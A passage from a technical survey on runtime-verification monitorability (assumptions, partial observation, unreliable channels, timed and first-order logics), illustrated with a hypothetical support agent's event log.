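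R3, "every ticket is eventually answered", fails the classical test. Now suppose that the agent answers within five events of a ticket's arrival as long as it is working, and that it never restarts after a crash. Every run then satisfies

$$G\big(ticket \to (\text{an answer comes within the next five events} \;\vee\; G\,\neg answer)\big)$$

Any prefix that this assumption allows can be extended with a ticket followed by five events that are not answers, because the agent may have crashed. The assumption then rules out any further answer, so the ticket stays open forever and the extended prefix is bad. R3 is therefore monitorable under the assumption.

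R3 even becomes a safety property, because every run that breaks it has a bad prefix ending at most five events after the unanswered ticket. The monitor reports every violation but can never report "satisfied", since the agent could still crash after the next ticket.

For the same requirement, Henzinger and Saraç instead assume that if a second request arrives before the first is acknowledged, no acknowledgement ever follows. Under this assumption, any prefix with two requests in a row is bad.

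Unlike the deadline in R4, these assumptions do not change the requirement. An agent that takes six events to answer still meets R3, but the monitor would wrongly report a violation. A monitor that relies on an assumption is sound only if the assumption is true.

### Stronger and combined assumptions

A stronger assumption allows fewer runs, which can make a property easier or harder to monitor. A good or bad prefix stays good or bad when it has fewer continuations, but the assumption can rule out the events that lead to a verdict.

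For example, "never delete a file, and eventually answer every ticket" passes the classical test only because a deletion would violate it. If the operator learns that the agent has no permission to delete files, they can rule out deletions. That leaves only R3 to decide, so the requirement is no longer monitorable. Henzinger and Saraç give an example of the same form.

On every run that is still possible, the monitor gives all the verdicts it gave before. The only verdicts lost are about deletions that could never have happened, and the new test result is a better guide to what the monitor can detect.

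Safety, co-safety and obligation properties don't have this problem. Henzinger and Saraç prove that a property in one of these classes under some assumption stays in that class under every stronger assumption, and that all such properties are monitorable. A safety property remains one because every violating run that is still possible keeps its bad prefix. R1 and R2 are therefore monitorable under every assumption, and R3 stays monitorable whatever else the operator learns about the agent that crashes.

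For other properties, combining two helpful assumptions can do harm. Suppose the agent must answer every ticket unless the operator at some point shuts it down or pauses it:

$$G(ticket \to F\,answer) \;\vee\; F\,shutdown \;\vee\; F\,pause$$

If only one of shutdowns and pauses is impossible, the other still makes any prefix good. If both are impossible, the requirement reduces to R3 and fails.

An operator who doesn't know which of two assumptions is true can rely only on their union, the set of runs that at least one of them allows. This can fail too, as a simplified version of an example by Henzinger and Saraç shows. Take the requirement $GF\,backup$ and these two assumptions:

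- If the agent ever restarts, backups continue forever. A restart then makes any prefix good.
- If the agent ever restarts, backups eventually stop. A restart then makes any prefix bad.

The requirement is monitorable under each assumption alone. But every run satisfies at least one of them, so their union allows all runs, and the requirement is not monitorable under the union. Henzinger and Saraç prove that a union preserves monitorability if the assumptions never lead to opposite verdicts, meaning that no prefix that is good under one has a continuation that is bad under the other.

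They also show how to construct a suitable assumption for any property, but the result can be useless. One construction removes every run that breaks the requirement but has no bad prefix, which leaves a safety property. For R3 this removes all the violating runs, which means assuming that the agent answers every ticket. A second construction removes the satisfying runs that have no good prefix, which for R3 means assuming that the agent leaves some ticket unanswered. A third removes every run. An assumption is worth using only if the operator has independent grounds for believing it.

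A well-founded assumption can also reduce the number of counters a monitor needs. Suppose that deletions must never outnumber approvals, and approvals must never outnumber tickets. A monitor needs two counters to check this, one for each comparison. If another component already guarantees that approvals never outnumber tickets, one counter is enough. Henzinger and Saraç prove that, for chains of any length, the monitor needs one fewer counter for each comparison that the assumption guarantees.

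### When the assumption turns out to be false

Cimatti, Tian and Tonetta (2019), in *Assumption-Based Runtime Verification with Partial Observability and Resets*, add a verdict for false assumptions. Their monitor uses a model of the system, and its output depends on which runs of the model fit everything observed so far:

| Runs of the model that fit the observations | Verdict |
|---|---|
| There are none | out of model |
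| They all meet the requirement | satisfied |
| They all break the requirement | violated |
| Some meet it and some break it | unknown |

To compute this, the monitor tracks two sets of states, leaving out any from which no infinite run is possible. The first set contains the states that the model and an automaton for the requirement could be in together. The second contains the states that the model and an automaton for the requirement's negation could be in together. The verdict is "violated" if only the first set is empty, "satisfied" if only the second is empty, and "out of model" if both are empty.

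In the earlier R3 example, the model assumes that the agent either answers within five events or never answers again. If a ticket is still unanswered after five events, the monitor outputs "violated". If an answer then arrives, no run of the model fits, and the output changes to "out of model". The operator can see that the earlier verdict rested on a false assumption and that the agent may only have been slow. Verdicts that depend on an assumption are therefore not final in the usual sense, because "satisfied" and "violated" can each change to "out of model", though never into each other.

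The monitor can detect a false assumption only if a finite prefix contradicts it. Suppose backups never stop under the model, but they stop in the real system. Every prefix is still the start of some run of the model, because backups could always resume, so the monitor never outputs "out of model".

A model of the system can also let a monitor reach a verdict earlier. In one example by Cimatti and colleagues, a production line adds one ingredient to each bottle at the first position and another at the second. Whenever the belt stops with a bottle at the third position, that bottle must contain both. The monitor cannot observe filling faults directly. In one run, a fault occurred at step 4. A monitor without the model reported the violation at step 10, once the bottle had reached the third position. The monitor with the model reported it at step 6, because the line never goes back to fill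 a bottle it has missed.

In random tests, assuming that a certain response would begin at most twice produced an earlier verdict on 372 of 500 runs for one formula from the Specification Patterns catalogue.

Their monitor can also be reset, after which it evaluates the requirement from the current event onward but keeps its information about the past. Suppose the agent must never delete a file, and its permissions allow at most one deletion. After a deletion, the monitor outputs "violated". If the operator resets it at a later event, it outputs "satisfied", because no second deletion is possible. Restarting the monitor from scratch would erase its record of the first deletion. *Assumption-Based Runtime Verification of Infinite-State Systems* (Cimatti, Tian and Tonetta, 2021) extends the approach to systems with infinitely many states.

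### Runs that look alike

If the monitor misses some events, different runs can look the same to it. It can then give a conclusive verdict only if all the runs that fit its observations satisfy the requirement, or all of them violate it. Ciccone and colleagues define verdicts this way for any kind of observation, including ordinary prefixes.

Hiding a single type of event can make a safety property non-monitorable. Take R1, "never delete a file without earlier approval", and suppose that people approve deletions by phone. The log then shows each approval only as *other*, the entry for irrelevant events. Suppose the monitor sees *other, delete*. Two prefixes fit:

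- *approve, delete*, after which R1 holds whatever happens next
- *other, delete*, which has already broken R1

No later event can show which of them occurred, so the observation is ugly and R1 fails the test. The monitor is still of some use, since a deletion as the first event is a definite violation. But a monitor that assumed *other* was never an approval would be unsound, because it would flag approved deletions.

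Bollig gives a general definition of monitorability for a system described by a Büchi automaton and an observer who sees only some propositions. The observer knows a fact if it is true in every run of the system that matches the observations so far. A requirement is monitorable if every possible observation has a possible finite continuation after which the observer knows whether the run meets the requirement.

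Whether a hidden event matters depends on its visible consequences. Bollig illustrates this with four systems in which an unobservable error may occur once. In the versions below, the error is a hidden deletion, the requirement is "never delete a file", and the log shows *working* at normal steps.

| Visible effect of a deletion | What the monitor can report |
|---|---|
| None | Nothing, ever |
| The log has a blank entry at that step | Every violation, immediately |
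| The log shows a disk warning from two steps later onward | Every violation, after two steps |
| The log shows a disk warning from some later step onward, with no limit on the delay | Every violation, after an unpredictable delay |

Only the first system makes the requirement non-monitorable. The blank entry is informative because the observer knows that the other steps always produce *working*.

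Bollig proves that an algorithm can decide monitorability in this setting if the requirement is an LTL formula. The algorithm builds three finite automata. The first recognises the observations that the system can produce, the second recognises those after which the observer knows that the run meets the requirement, and the third recognises those after which the observer knows that the run violates it. The algorithm runs the automata in parallel and checks whether every reachable combination of states can still lead to one in which the observer knows whether the run meets the requirement. This check is the classical search for a trap, restricted to observations that the system can produce.

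### Channels that change events

A log may leave out the same events every time, but a faulty connection is less predictable. Data from NASA's Mars Science Laboratory rover, for instance, arrive out of order, and some low-priority messages take days. Kauffman, Havelund and Fischmeister (2021), in *What can we monitor over unreliable channels?*, describe a channel by the changes it can make to a prefix:

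- **Loss** removes an event.
- **Corruption** replaces an event with any other event.
- **Repetition**, which they call "stutter", inserts a second copy of an event right after the first.
- **Reordering** swaps two neighbouring events.

A channel may make such changes any number of times, and the monitor has no information about where it made them. Loss, corruption and repetition together can turn any non-empty prefix into any other.

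A property is immune to a kind of change if that change never alters the verdict. Kauffman and colleagues call a property monitorable over a channel if it is monitorable in the ordinary sense and also immune to the channel's changes. Immunity alone is not enough, because R3 is immune to every change simply by always having the verdict "unknown".

Immunity also depends on which verdicts the monitor uses. The variant of R3 with a shutdown is immune to reordering if the verdicts are "satisfied", "violated" and "unknown", because only the presence of a shutdown affects the verdict. It is no longer immune if the monitor outputs "presumably true" or "presumably false" instead of "unknown", because *ticket, answer* leaves no ticket open, while *answer, ticket* does. Kauffman and colleagues define monitorability using the first three verdicts.

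They prove that a property immune to one change of a given kind is immune to any number of such changes, because each change in a series leaves the verdict unchanged.

This result makes immunity to loss a very strong condition. Suppose a requirement is immune to loss and has a good prefix. Adding any event $x$ to the end leaves the prefix good. If the channel then loses everything except $x$, immunity implies that $x$ alone is a good prefix. Every run starts with some such event, so every run meets the requirement. The same argument with a bad prefix shows that no run meets it. So over a channel that can lose any event, the only monitorable requirements are the trivial ones that every run meets or no run meets. The same is true if the channel can corrupt any prefix into any other of the same length.

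### Verdicts that remain trustworthy

Individual verdicts can still be useful when a property is not immune. Kauffman and colleagues call a verdict trustworthy if, whenever the monitor gives it for the received prefix, it would have given the same verdict for the original prefix. For example, if a lossy channel delivers a backup, the agent did write one, so R2's "satisfied" verdict is trustworthy. Its "unknown" verdict is not, because the channel may have lost a backup.

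Applying their definitions to some of the agent's requirements gives this table:

| Requirement | Loss | Corruption | Repetition | Reordering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $G\,\neg delete$ | "violated" is trustworthy | no conclusive verdict is trustworthy | immune | immune |
| R2: $F\,backup$ | "satisfied" is trustworthy | no conclusive verdict is trustworthy | immune | immune |
| R1: $\neg delete\;W\;approve$ | no conclusive verdict is trustworthy | no conclusive verdict is trustworthy | immune | no conclusive verdict is trustworthy |
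| $X\,approve$ | no conclusive verdict is trustworthy | no conclusive verdict is trustworthy | no conclusive verdict is trustworthy | no conclusive verdict is trustworthy |

Lost events harm the monitoring of R1 more than that of $G\,\neg delete$, although both are safety properties. If the channel loses the approval from *approve, delete*, the monitor reports a violation that never happened. If it loses the first deletion from *delete, approve, delete*, the monitor reports "satisfied" on a run that violated R1.

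The effect of loss on a requirement's verdicts therefore depends on how inserting events can change them, not on the requirement's place in the safety–progress hierarchy. This is because the original prefix is the received one with the lost events put back. If insertions can never turn a satisfying run into a violating one, "satisfied" is trustworthy, and Kauffman and colleagues call the property "tolerant". If insertions can never turn a violating run into a satisfying one, the property is "permissive" and "violated" is trustworthy.

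Repetition is easier to deal with, because every LTL formula without the operator X is immune to it, and so are some formulas with X. A property is immune to reordering if its verdict depends only on how many times each event has occurred, as in "the agent writes at least three backups". The verdict may still come later than on the original run, but Kauffman and colleagues do not count this delay as a difference.

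An operator can often get a better result by describing the channel more precisely. Kauffman and colleagues mention protocols that guarantee delivery only for high-priority messages. If the agent's log delivers approvals and deletions intact and in order, and can lose only other events, R1 is immune to those losses. It may therefore be easier to improve the delivery of those two types of event than to change the rule.

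These definitions treat every possible fault alike, however rare, so bounding the probability of a wrong verdict requires a probabilistic model. Corruption also includes cases where a classifier mislabels an agent's action, although such errors may follow a pattern.

### Deciding immunity

We can decide immunity from a finite-state monitor because it is enough to test one change. For reordering, we compare the states after $xy$ and $yx$, starting from each reachable state and for each pair of events $x$ and $y$. The property is immune if the two states always produce the same verdicts, both immediately and after every continuation. R1 fails this test at the start, where *approve, delete* leads to "satisfied" and *delete, approve* leads to "violated". For loss, we compare each state with the state after one more event. For repetition, we compare the states after $x$ and $xx$, and for corruption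 those after $x$ and $y$.

*Monitorability Over Unreliable Channels* (2019), an earlier paper by the same researchers, gives an algorithm that tests a finite automaton for immunity. The algorithm is fixed-parameter tractable, meaning its running time grows steeply only with one parameter of the input and stays manageable while that parameter is small.

Deciding whether a property is monitorable over a channel also requires the classical monitorability test. Kauffman and colleagues (2021) credit Peled and Havelund with proving that this test is EXPSPACE-complete. For LTL formulas, that result would close the gap described earlier, which Bollig still leaves open.

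### A logic for noisy monitoring

Papers define immunity and trustworthiness differently, just as they do monitorability. *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* proposes a logic, EDMon, in which researchers can state the definitions side by side. It extends LTL with operators for observing further events, for changes to the observed prefix, and for what that prefix determines. A formula can combine, repeat or reverse the four basic kinds of change. A change affects only the prefix observed so far, not the future of the run.

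For example, let $D\varphi$ mean that the observed prefix guarantees $\varphi$, and let $\langle loss \rangle$ mean "after some possible loss". The claim that "satisfied" is trustworthy over a lossy channel then becomes

$$\langle loss \rangle\, D\varphi \;\to\; D\varphi$$

In words, if losing an event would leave a prefix that guarantees $\varphi$, then the original prefix guarantees $\varphi$ too. This is true for every prefix if $\varphi$ is $F\,backup$. It is false for R1, because *delete, approve* guarantees a violation, but losing the deletion leaves *approve*, which guarantees that R1 holds.

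## Requirements with deadlines

R3 fails the classical test because a missing answer could always come later. R4 allows only 60 seconds for an answer. Once a ticket has waited longer than that, nothing the agent does can repair the run, so the prefix is bad. Every violation of R4 produces such a prefix, which makes R4 a safety property. Its monitor reports every missed deadline but never reports "satisfied", because another ticket could always arrive and wait too long.

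Other timed requirements set a minimum delay. *Time for Timed Monitorability* gives the example of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose control program had to wait eight seconds before switching between X-ray and electron modes. The paper suggests that monitoring this rule might have saved lives. A monitor can detect an early switch when it happens, but a missed deadline is harder to detect because no event marks it.

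### Timed words and metric temporal logic

A timed word is a run in which every event carries a timestamp, and the timestamps never decrease. For example, $(ticket, 0)\,(backup, 12)\,(answer, 45)$ is a finite prefix of a timed word, with times in seconds.

Metric temporal logic (MTL) adds a time interval $I$ to the "until" operator of LTL. The formula $\varphi\,U_I\,\psi$ is true at position $i$ if $\psi$ is true at some position $k \ge i$, the time between the two events lies in $I$, and $\varphi$ is true at every position from $i$ up to but not including $k$. As in LTL, $F_I\psi$ is short for $true\,U_I\,\psi$, and $G_I\varphi$ is short for $\neg F_I\neg\varphi$. An operator without an interval has no time limit. R4 is therefore

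$$G(ticket \to F_{[0,60]}\,answer)$$

A common restriction of MTL, metric interval temporal logic (MITL), forbids intervals that consist of a single instant, so it can express "within 60 seconds" but not "exactly 60 seconds later".

### Verdicts without a new event

A monitor for timed requirements needs to know the current time as well as the events so far. *Time for Timed Monitorability* illustrates this with the formula $F_{[0,10]}\,a \wedge G_{[0,20]}\,\neg b$. For the support agent, let $a$ be a backup and $b$ a deletion:

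$$F_{[0,10]}\,backup \;\wedge\; G_{[0,20]}\,\neg delete$$

MTL measures these intervals from the first event, but the paper's example measures them from time 0. We assume that every log begins with a *start* event at time 0, so the two agree.

| Events after *start* | Current time | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| backup at 3 | 4 | unknown | the agent could still delete a file by 20 |
| backup at 11 | 11 | violated | the backup came too late |
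| backup at 3, ticket at 7 | 13 | unknown | the agent could still delete a file by 20 |
| backup at 3, ticket at 7, deletion at 12 | 12 | violated | the deletion came too early |
| backup at 3, ticket at 7, ticket at 22 | 22 | satisfied | both periods are over |
| backup at 3, ticket at 7 | 22 | satisfied | both periods are over |

The third and last rows contain the same events and differ only in time. A monitor can also detect a violation without a new event. If nothing follows *start*, the verdict becomes "violated" as soon as 10 seconds have passed.

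A monitor that updates its verdict only when an event arrives will give such verdicts late. Bollig describes a system that either produces an error before time 1 or produces nothing until after time 100. If no error occurs, an observer with a clock can tell at time 1, but an event-driven monitor cannot react until the next event, at least 99 time units later. R4's monitor therefore needs a time-out to report a missed answer promptly.

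A time-out can report a false violation when log entries arrive late. Suppose the agent answers after 59 seconds, but the log entry takes five seconds to reach the monitor. A time-out at 60 seconds then reports a violation that did not happen. A missing log entry shows a violation only if every event up to the deadline has already reached the monitor, so the operator should allow for the log's longest delay before trusting the verdict.

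### Time has to move on

The claim that every violation of R4 has a bad prefix relies on an assumption about time. Amara, Foughali and colleagues (2026), in *On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics*, give the example of a run whose events occur at times

$$\tfrac{1}{2},\; \tfrac{3}{4},\; \tfrac{7}{8},\; \tfrac{15}{16},\; \ldots$$

This run contains infinitely many events, but its clock never reaches 1. Suppose a ticket arrives at time 0 and no later event is an answer. The run breaks R4 because it contains no answer, but none of its prefixes is bad, because the next event could always be an answer that meets the deadline. If such runs were possible, R4 would not be a safety property, and no sound monitor could report every violation.

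Without the assumption, R4 would lose the stronger guarantee but still pass the classical test, because any prefix becomes bad if a ticket arrives and the next event comes 61 seconds later.

Like Bollig, Amara and colleagues exclude these runs by requiring timestamps to grow without bound. Excluding them loses nothing in practice, because no real system can fit infinitely many events into one second. But the requirement also implies that another event always arrives, which is not true of an agent that crashes and stops logging. The event-driven monitors that Amara and colleagues use would never report the tickets such an agent leaves open. Adding a regular clock tick to the log solves this problem.

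### Timed automata

A timed automaton is a finite automaton with clocks. All clocks run at the same speed, a transition can require a clock to be above or below some whole number, and it can reset clocks to zero. R3's automaton had two states, "nothing open" and "ticket open". For R4, we add one clock and a third state, "violated":

- In "nothing open", a ticket resets the clock and moves the automaton to "ticket open".
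- In "ticket open", an answer at 60 seconds or less moves it back. Any other event in that time changes nothing. This includes further tickets, because the oldest open ticket has the earliest deadline and one answer settles them all.
- In "ticket open", any event after more than 60 seconds moves it to "violated", where it stays.

The automaton accepts a run that visits "nothing open" infinitely often. It can reach "violated" from both of its other states, so it has no trap and R4 passes the classical test.

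One clock is enough because an answer can never be too early. If an answer had to come between 50 and 60 seconds after its ticket, the same answer could be in time for one ticket and too early for another, so the monitor would have to remember several arrival times. Amara and colleagues note that no fixed amount of memory is enough for such requirements in general, unless the number of events in a given time is limited.

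### What algorithms can decide

R4's automaton is deterministic, and for timed automata this determines whether an algorithm can carry out the classical test.

*Time for Timed Monitorability* proves that both classical and weak monitorability are decidable for deterministic timed Muller automata. A Muller automaton has a list of sets of states, and it accepts a run if the states visited infinitely often form one of these sets. If the automaton is deterministic and always has a move, replacing the list with all the sets not on it gives an automaton with the same states and clocks that accepts the complement.

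After any observation, such an automaton is in exactly one state with one set of clock values. The verdict is "violated" if the automaton can accept no continuation from there, and "satisfied" if its complement can accept none. The algorithm works backwards from these conclusive situations to find every situation that can lead to one, then looks for a trap, as in the untimed case. Because clock values are real numbers, there are infinitely many situations, so the algorithm groups them into zones, each described by comparisons such as "the clock is at most 60".

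The paper proves that neither test is decidable for nondeterministic timed Büchi automata. These automata can express more requirements, but no algorithm can determine whether one accepts every timed word. The proof for the classical test reuses Diekert and colleagues' construction with the extra event *end*. That construction would turn any algorithm for testing monitorability into one for testing whether an automaton accepts every finite sequence, which is also undecidable for nondeterministic timed automata.

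Even computing the current verdict is impossible in general if the monitor has only a nondeterministic automaton for the requirement. Before any event has occurred, the verdict is "satisfied" exactly when the automaton accepts every timed word, which is undecidable. The verdict becomes computable if the monitor also has an automaton for the negation. Both automata can always be built for an MITL formula, because its negation is also in MITL and every MITL formula translates into a timed Büchi automaton. It remains open whether having both automata also makes classical monitorability decidable.

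A different result by Bollig shows, without any such test, that every formula consisting of "always" and a timed condition on the past and present passes the classical test. R4 has this form if we restate it as "at no event has a ticket been open for more than 60 seconds". The past is easier to handle because a fixed number of clocks can summarise it, whereas conditions on the future can leave many deadlines pending at once. It is an open question whether monitorability is decidable for the full timed logic in Bollig's notes, which also refers to the future.

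### How soon a verdict can come

An "unknown" verdict is more useful if it comes with an estimate of how long it must last. *Time for Timed Monitorability* defines two such estimates, called horizons.

The step horizon is the smallest number of further events that could produce a verdict. For R4, it is one when a ticket is open. When no ticket is open, it is two, because a ticket must arrive first, followed by any event more than 60 seconds later. For deterministic automata, this number can be found by searching the reachable zones.

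For nondeterministic automata, an algorithm can decide whether the verdict "violated" is possible within $n$ events, but not whether "satisfied" is. The automaton has only finitely many paths of that length, so the condition that some choice of events and timestamps makes every path end where the automaton can accept nothing is a statement about real numbers that an algorithm can check. For "satisfied", even the case $n = 0$ requires deciding whether the automaton accepts everything, which no algorithm can do.

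A time horizon is the least time that must pass before each verdict is possible, however many events occur. For example, an agent may be required to write a backup between 20 and 40 seconds after it starts. If the only event so far is a ticket at 5.1 seconds, "satisfied" is at least 14.9 seconds away and "violated" at least 34.9 seconds away. If both times are infinite, no verdict is possible and the operator can switch off the monitor. For deterministic timed Muller automata, an algorithm computes both times by finding the fastest route to each verdict.

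For R4, "satisfied" is always infinitely far away. If the oldest open ticket has waited 45 seconds, "violated" is 15 seconds away. If no ticket is open, "violated" is 60 seconds away, because a new ticket could arrive immediately.

The paper also describes a less computationally demanding way to calculate the time until a verdict if no more events arrive, which is the value to use for a time-out. For R4, this is 15 seconds for the ticket that has waited 45 seconds, and no timer is needed while no ticket is open.

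### A rule based on counting negations

Amara and colleagues instead call a formula monitorable if a sound monitor reports every violation or every satisfaction, and they look for such formulas by their form.

$T^{lin}$ is a logic introduced in a 2025 conference paper and extended in 2026. A $T^{lin}$ formula can record the time of an event, compare recorded times, and repeat part of itself from one event to the next. A repetition marked *min* has to end after finitely many events, as in "eventually a backup", while one marked *max* may continue forever, as in "never a deletion". The logic can express everything MTL can and more, such as "every second event is a backup, as long as it falls within a given period".

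The form of the repetitions shows what a monitor can report:

- If a formula contains only *max*, a monitor can report every violation.
- If it contains only *min*, a monitor can report every satisfaction.
- If every repetition has a time limit that must run out, a monitor can report both. Since time moves on, *min* and *max* then mean the same.

Amara and colleagues prove that these fragments are the largest possible for their monitoring language. If one of their monitors reports every violation of some formula, that formula is equivalent to one that contains only *max*. The proof translates the monitor back into a formula, which must describe the same property because the monitor rejects exactly the violating runs. The 2025 version covered only monitors that could process any event at any time, and the 2026 version removes this restriction. Neither version rules out that monitors outside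 their language could handle more formulas.

Deadlines enlarge the class of completely monitorable requirements. Without time, and with finitely many types of event, a monitor can settle each such requirement within a fixed number of events. The requirement "The agent writes a backup between 5 and 8 seconds after it starts" has no such limit, because any number of events can happen in 8 seconds. Its monitor still reaches a verdict on every run, no later than the first event after the 8 seconds.

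For MTL, the results reduce to a rule that an operator can apply by hand:

1. Write the formula using only "until", "next", "and" and "not".
2. Ignore every "next", and every "until" with a finite deadline.
3. For each remaining "until", count the negations that it stands under.
4. If all the counts are odd, a monitor can report every violation. If all are even, a monitor can report every satisfaction. If no "until" remains, it can report both.

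R4 becomes

$$\neg\big(true\;U\;(ticket \wedge \neg(true\;U_{[0,60]}\,answer))\big)$$

The inner "until" has a deadline, so we ignore it. The outer one stands under one negation, so a monitor can report every violation.

R3 is the same formula without the deadline, so both "until" operators count. The outer one is under one negation and the inner one is under two. Because one number is odd and the other is even, the rule gives no answer. We already know from the argument about R3's prefixes that no verdict on it is possible.

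Mixed counts do not always mean failure, because the rule depends on how someone writes the formula. R1, as $G\,\neg delete \vee (\neg delete\;U\;approve)$, has one odd count and one even count. But we can also write R1 as

$$\neg(\neg approve\;U\;delete)$$

This formula means that no deletion occurs before the first approval. Its only "until" is under one negation, so by the rule, a monitor can report every violation. Amara and colleagues do not claim that the rule covers every monitorable MTL formula.

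### Where the two definitions disagree

*Time for Timed Monitorability* keeps the classical definition, in which a verdict only has to remain possible. Amara and colleagues object that such a monitor may miss infinitely many violating runs and infinitely many satisfying ones. Here is their example with the agent's events:

$$G\big(ticket \to F_{[2,5]}(answer \wedge F\,ticket)\big)$$

One requirement is that every ticket must get an answer 2 to 5 seconds later, and another ticket must eventually arrive after that answer. It passes the classical test because any prefix becomes bad if a ticket arrives and the next event comes 10 seconds later.

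The requirement is not monitorable under the definition of Amara and colleagues. Suppose a ticket arrives at time 1, the agent answers at time 4, and only further answers follow. This run breaks the requirement because no second ticket arrives. No monitor can report the violation, because a second ticket could still arrive after any prefix. A run with no tickets satisfies the requirement, but a monitor cannot confirm this, because an unanswered ticket could follow.

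The classical result is correct but gives little information about half of the requirement. A monitor for the full formula reports exactly the same violations as a monitor for the deadline alone, $G(ticket \to F_{[2,5]}\,answer)$. An operator who relied on the classical test might believe that the monitor also checks for the next ticket. The negation rule provides a useful warning because its counts are mixed for the full formula and odd for the deadline alone.

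The choice of definition makes no difference for R4. Any requirement that meets the stricter definition also meets the classical one, by the same argument as for untimed safety and co-safety properties.

### Accepting a later verdict

The two papers also differ on when a monitor has to give its verdict. *Time for Timed Monitorability* requires the verdict as soon as the events observed so far determine whether the formula holds. If every possible run satisfies a formula, the monitor must therefore report "satisfied" before the first event. No algorithm can decide for every MTL formula whether all runs satisfy it, so no algorithm can compute these earliest verdicts for all of MTL.

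Amara and colleagues avoid the problem by allowing a monitor to be late. They build it piece by piece from the formula, without asking whether the pieces are compatible. Suppose an operator combines R4 with a rule that forbids all answers:

$$G(ticket \to F_{[0,60]}\,answer) \;\wedge\; G\,\neg answer$$

The first ticket already makes a violation certain, because the agent must answer it and must not answer it. The monitor checks the two parts separately, so it reports the violation only when the agent answers or an event arrives after the 60 seconds. It still reports every violation, but reporting each one at the earliest moment would require detecting every such conflict between parts of a formula, which no algorithm can do for MTL.

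The operator can avoid this delay with MITL, because the earliest verdicts are computable for MITL formulas. R4 is an MITL formula, so the operator can use the negation rule to establish that a monitor will catch every violation. The monitor can then use the automata for R4 and its negation to give each verdict as early as possible.

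## Requirements about data values

Any earlier approval satisfies R1, whichever file it was for. R5 is stricter and requires that, before the agent deletes a file, someone entitled to approve that file has approved it. To check R5, the monitor needs events that carry data, such as *approve(Ann, a.txt)*, and the formula needs variables for files and people.

First-order temporal logic adds such variables to LTL, with the quantifiers ∀ ("for every") and ∃ ("there is"). We also need a past operator O, "once", which is true if its argument is true now or was true at an earlier event. R5 is then

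$$G\,\forall f\,\big(delete(f) \to \exists p\; O\,(approve(p,f) \wedge entitled(p,f))\big)$$

The person must be entitled at the time of the approval, because *entitled* is inside the O. The monitor could look up this fact in a permissions database instead of reading it from the log. *From propositional to first-order monitoring* (Bauer, Küster and Vegliach, 2013) allows facts from both kinds of source. In its example, phone apps may send text messages only to numbers in the user's contacts. The messages appear in the log, and a program looks up the contacts.

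If there were only three files and two people, we could replace ∀ with "and" over the files and ∃ with "or" over the people, and get an ordinary LTL formula. With no limit on the number of files, no finite-state monitor can check R5. Suppose people have approved some of $k$ files. The monitor's state must record exactly which ones, because the agent may delete any of the $k$ files next. There are $2^k$ possible sets of approved files, so the monitor needs at least $2^k$ states, and $k$ can be arbitrarily large.

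The definitions of good and bad prefixes still apply. R5 is a safety property, because the first deletion without a valid approval makes the prefix bad. Unlike R1, it has no good prefixes. Any prefix involves only finitely many files, so the agent could next delete one that nobody has approved.

Papers use "monitorable" for two different properties of such formulas. One is the classical condition that a verdict always remains possible. The other is that a program can evaluate the formula at each step using finite tables. R5 has both properties, but many formulas have only one.

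### Why no algorithm can run the classical test

A formula about a single event can already describe a complicated table. Suppose one event records a company's whole organisation chart, and consider these conditions:

- The chart is not empty, and everyone in it has a superior in it.
- A superior's superior is also one's own superior.
- Nobody is their own superior.

No finite chart meets all three, because following superiors upward must eventually lead back to someone already visited, who would then be their own superior. This proof is short, but by Trakhtenbrot's theorem no algorithm can determine for every first-order sentence whether some finite table satisfies it.

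Bauer, Küster and Vegliach use this theorem to show that no algorithm can decide whether a formula in their logic is satisfiable. The same idea rules out an algorithm for the classical test. Let $\theta$ be any first-order statement about one event that does not mention backups, and consider

$$F\,\theta \;\wedge\; GF\,backup$$

If no event can satisfy $\theta$, no run meets this requirement, so every prefix is bad and the requirement passes the classical test. If some event can satisfy $\theta$, every prefix is ugly, because continuing with that event and then endless backups would meet the requirement, while continuing with a run in which backups stop would break it. An algorithm for the classical test would therefore decide whether $\theta$ is satisfiable, and no algorithm can do that. The same formula shows that no algorithm can decide weak monitorability.

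A similar limit applies to monitoring at runtime. A one-event prefix is bad for $X\varphi$ exactly when no run satisfies $\varphi$. Bauer, Küster and Vegliach prove that no algorithm can decide for every formula whether some run satisfies it, even when the meaning of every looked-up fact is fixed. Therefore, no monitor for their logic can recognise every bad prefix of every formula.

A monitor can still promise that its conclusive verdicts are correct and that it will never withdraw them. Theirs starts a separate submonitor for each value that a quantifier covers in the current event. This makes it sound, but it can miss conflicts between submonitors. Suppose a formula requires that the agent eventually answers every ticket in the first event, and also that it never answers any of them:

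$$\forall t{:}ticket\;F\,answer(t) \;\wedge\; \forall t{:}ticket\;G\,\neg answer(t)$$

Here $\forall t{:}ticket$ means "for every ticket in the current event". A single ticket in the first event makes the prefix bad. But neither submonitor can reach a verdict until the agent answers, so if the agent never answers, the output stays "unknown" forever.

Evaluating a formula on a finished log is easier. Bauer, Küster and Vegliach prove that this is PSPACE-complete if looking up facts takes only polynomial memory. But repeating the evaluation as the log grows does not solve the original problem, because the result can change with each event.

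### Restricting the data

Some restrictions on the data make exact verdicts computable again. Gianola, Montali and Winkler (2026), in *Monitoring Data-aware Temporal Properties (Extended Version)*, study runs that eventually end, and their monitor considers every finite continuation. In their example, an agent receives concert ticket offers and must keep the cheapest one for a certain concert bookmarked. If the operator also requires the agent to end up with a particular €100 ticket, that requirement is permanently violated once the agent bookmarks one for €95, because the agent may never switch back to a more expensive ticket. A monitor that checks only the events so far would not report the violation until the end of the run.

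Their method works backwards from the accepting states of an automaton for the requirement. For each state, it computes which conditions on the current data still allow the run to end in acceptance and, separately, which still allow it to end in rejection. The calculation finishes if only finitely many different conditions arise. Gianola and colleagues prove that this happens for several classes of formula. In one, which includes the concert example, references between database tables never form a cycle, and the formula compares numbers but does no arithmetic with them. In another, the verdict depends on only a limited number of earlier steps.

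No algorithm can compute these verdicts for every formula with linear arithmetic over the real numbers. The positive results also exclude quantifiers, so they do not cover R5 as written.

### Rules about the past

R5 avoids the problem more simply, because the condition after its G refers only to the present and the past. The monitor can therefore check that condition at each event without considering any continuation. As in LTL, every rule of this form is a safety property and so passes the classical test, whatever data it mentions.

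A hidden contradiction in the rule can delay the monitor's report, as it can with some timed monitors. Avoiding this delay would again require solving the satisfiability problem.

Havelund, Peled and Ulus, in *First Order Temporal Logic Monitoring with BDDs*, address the remaining difficulty of storing the data. An ordinary past-time monitor needs one bit for each part of the formula, recording whether that part is currently true. When the formula refers to data values, the monitor instead needs the set of values for which each part is true. For R5, one such set contains the files with a valid approval. Each valid approval adds a file to the set, and deleting a file outside the set is a violation.

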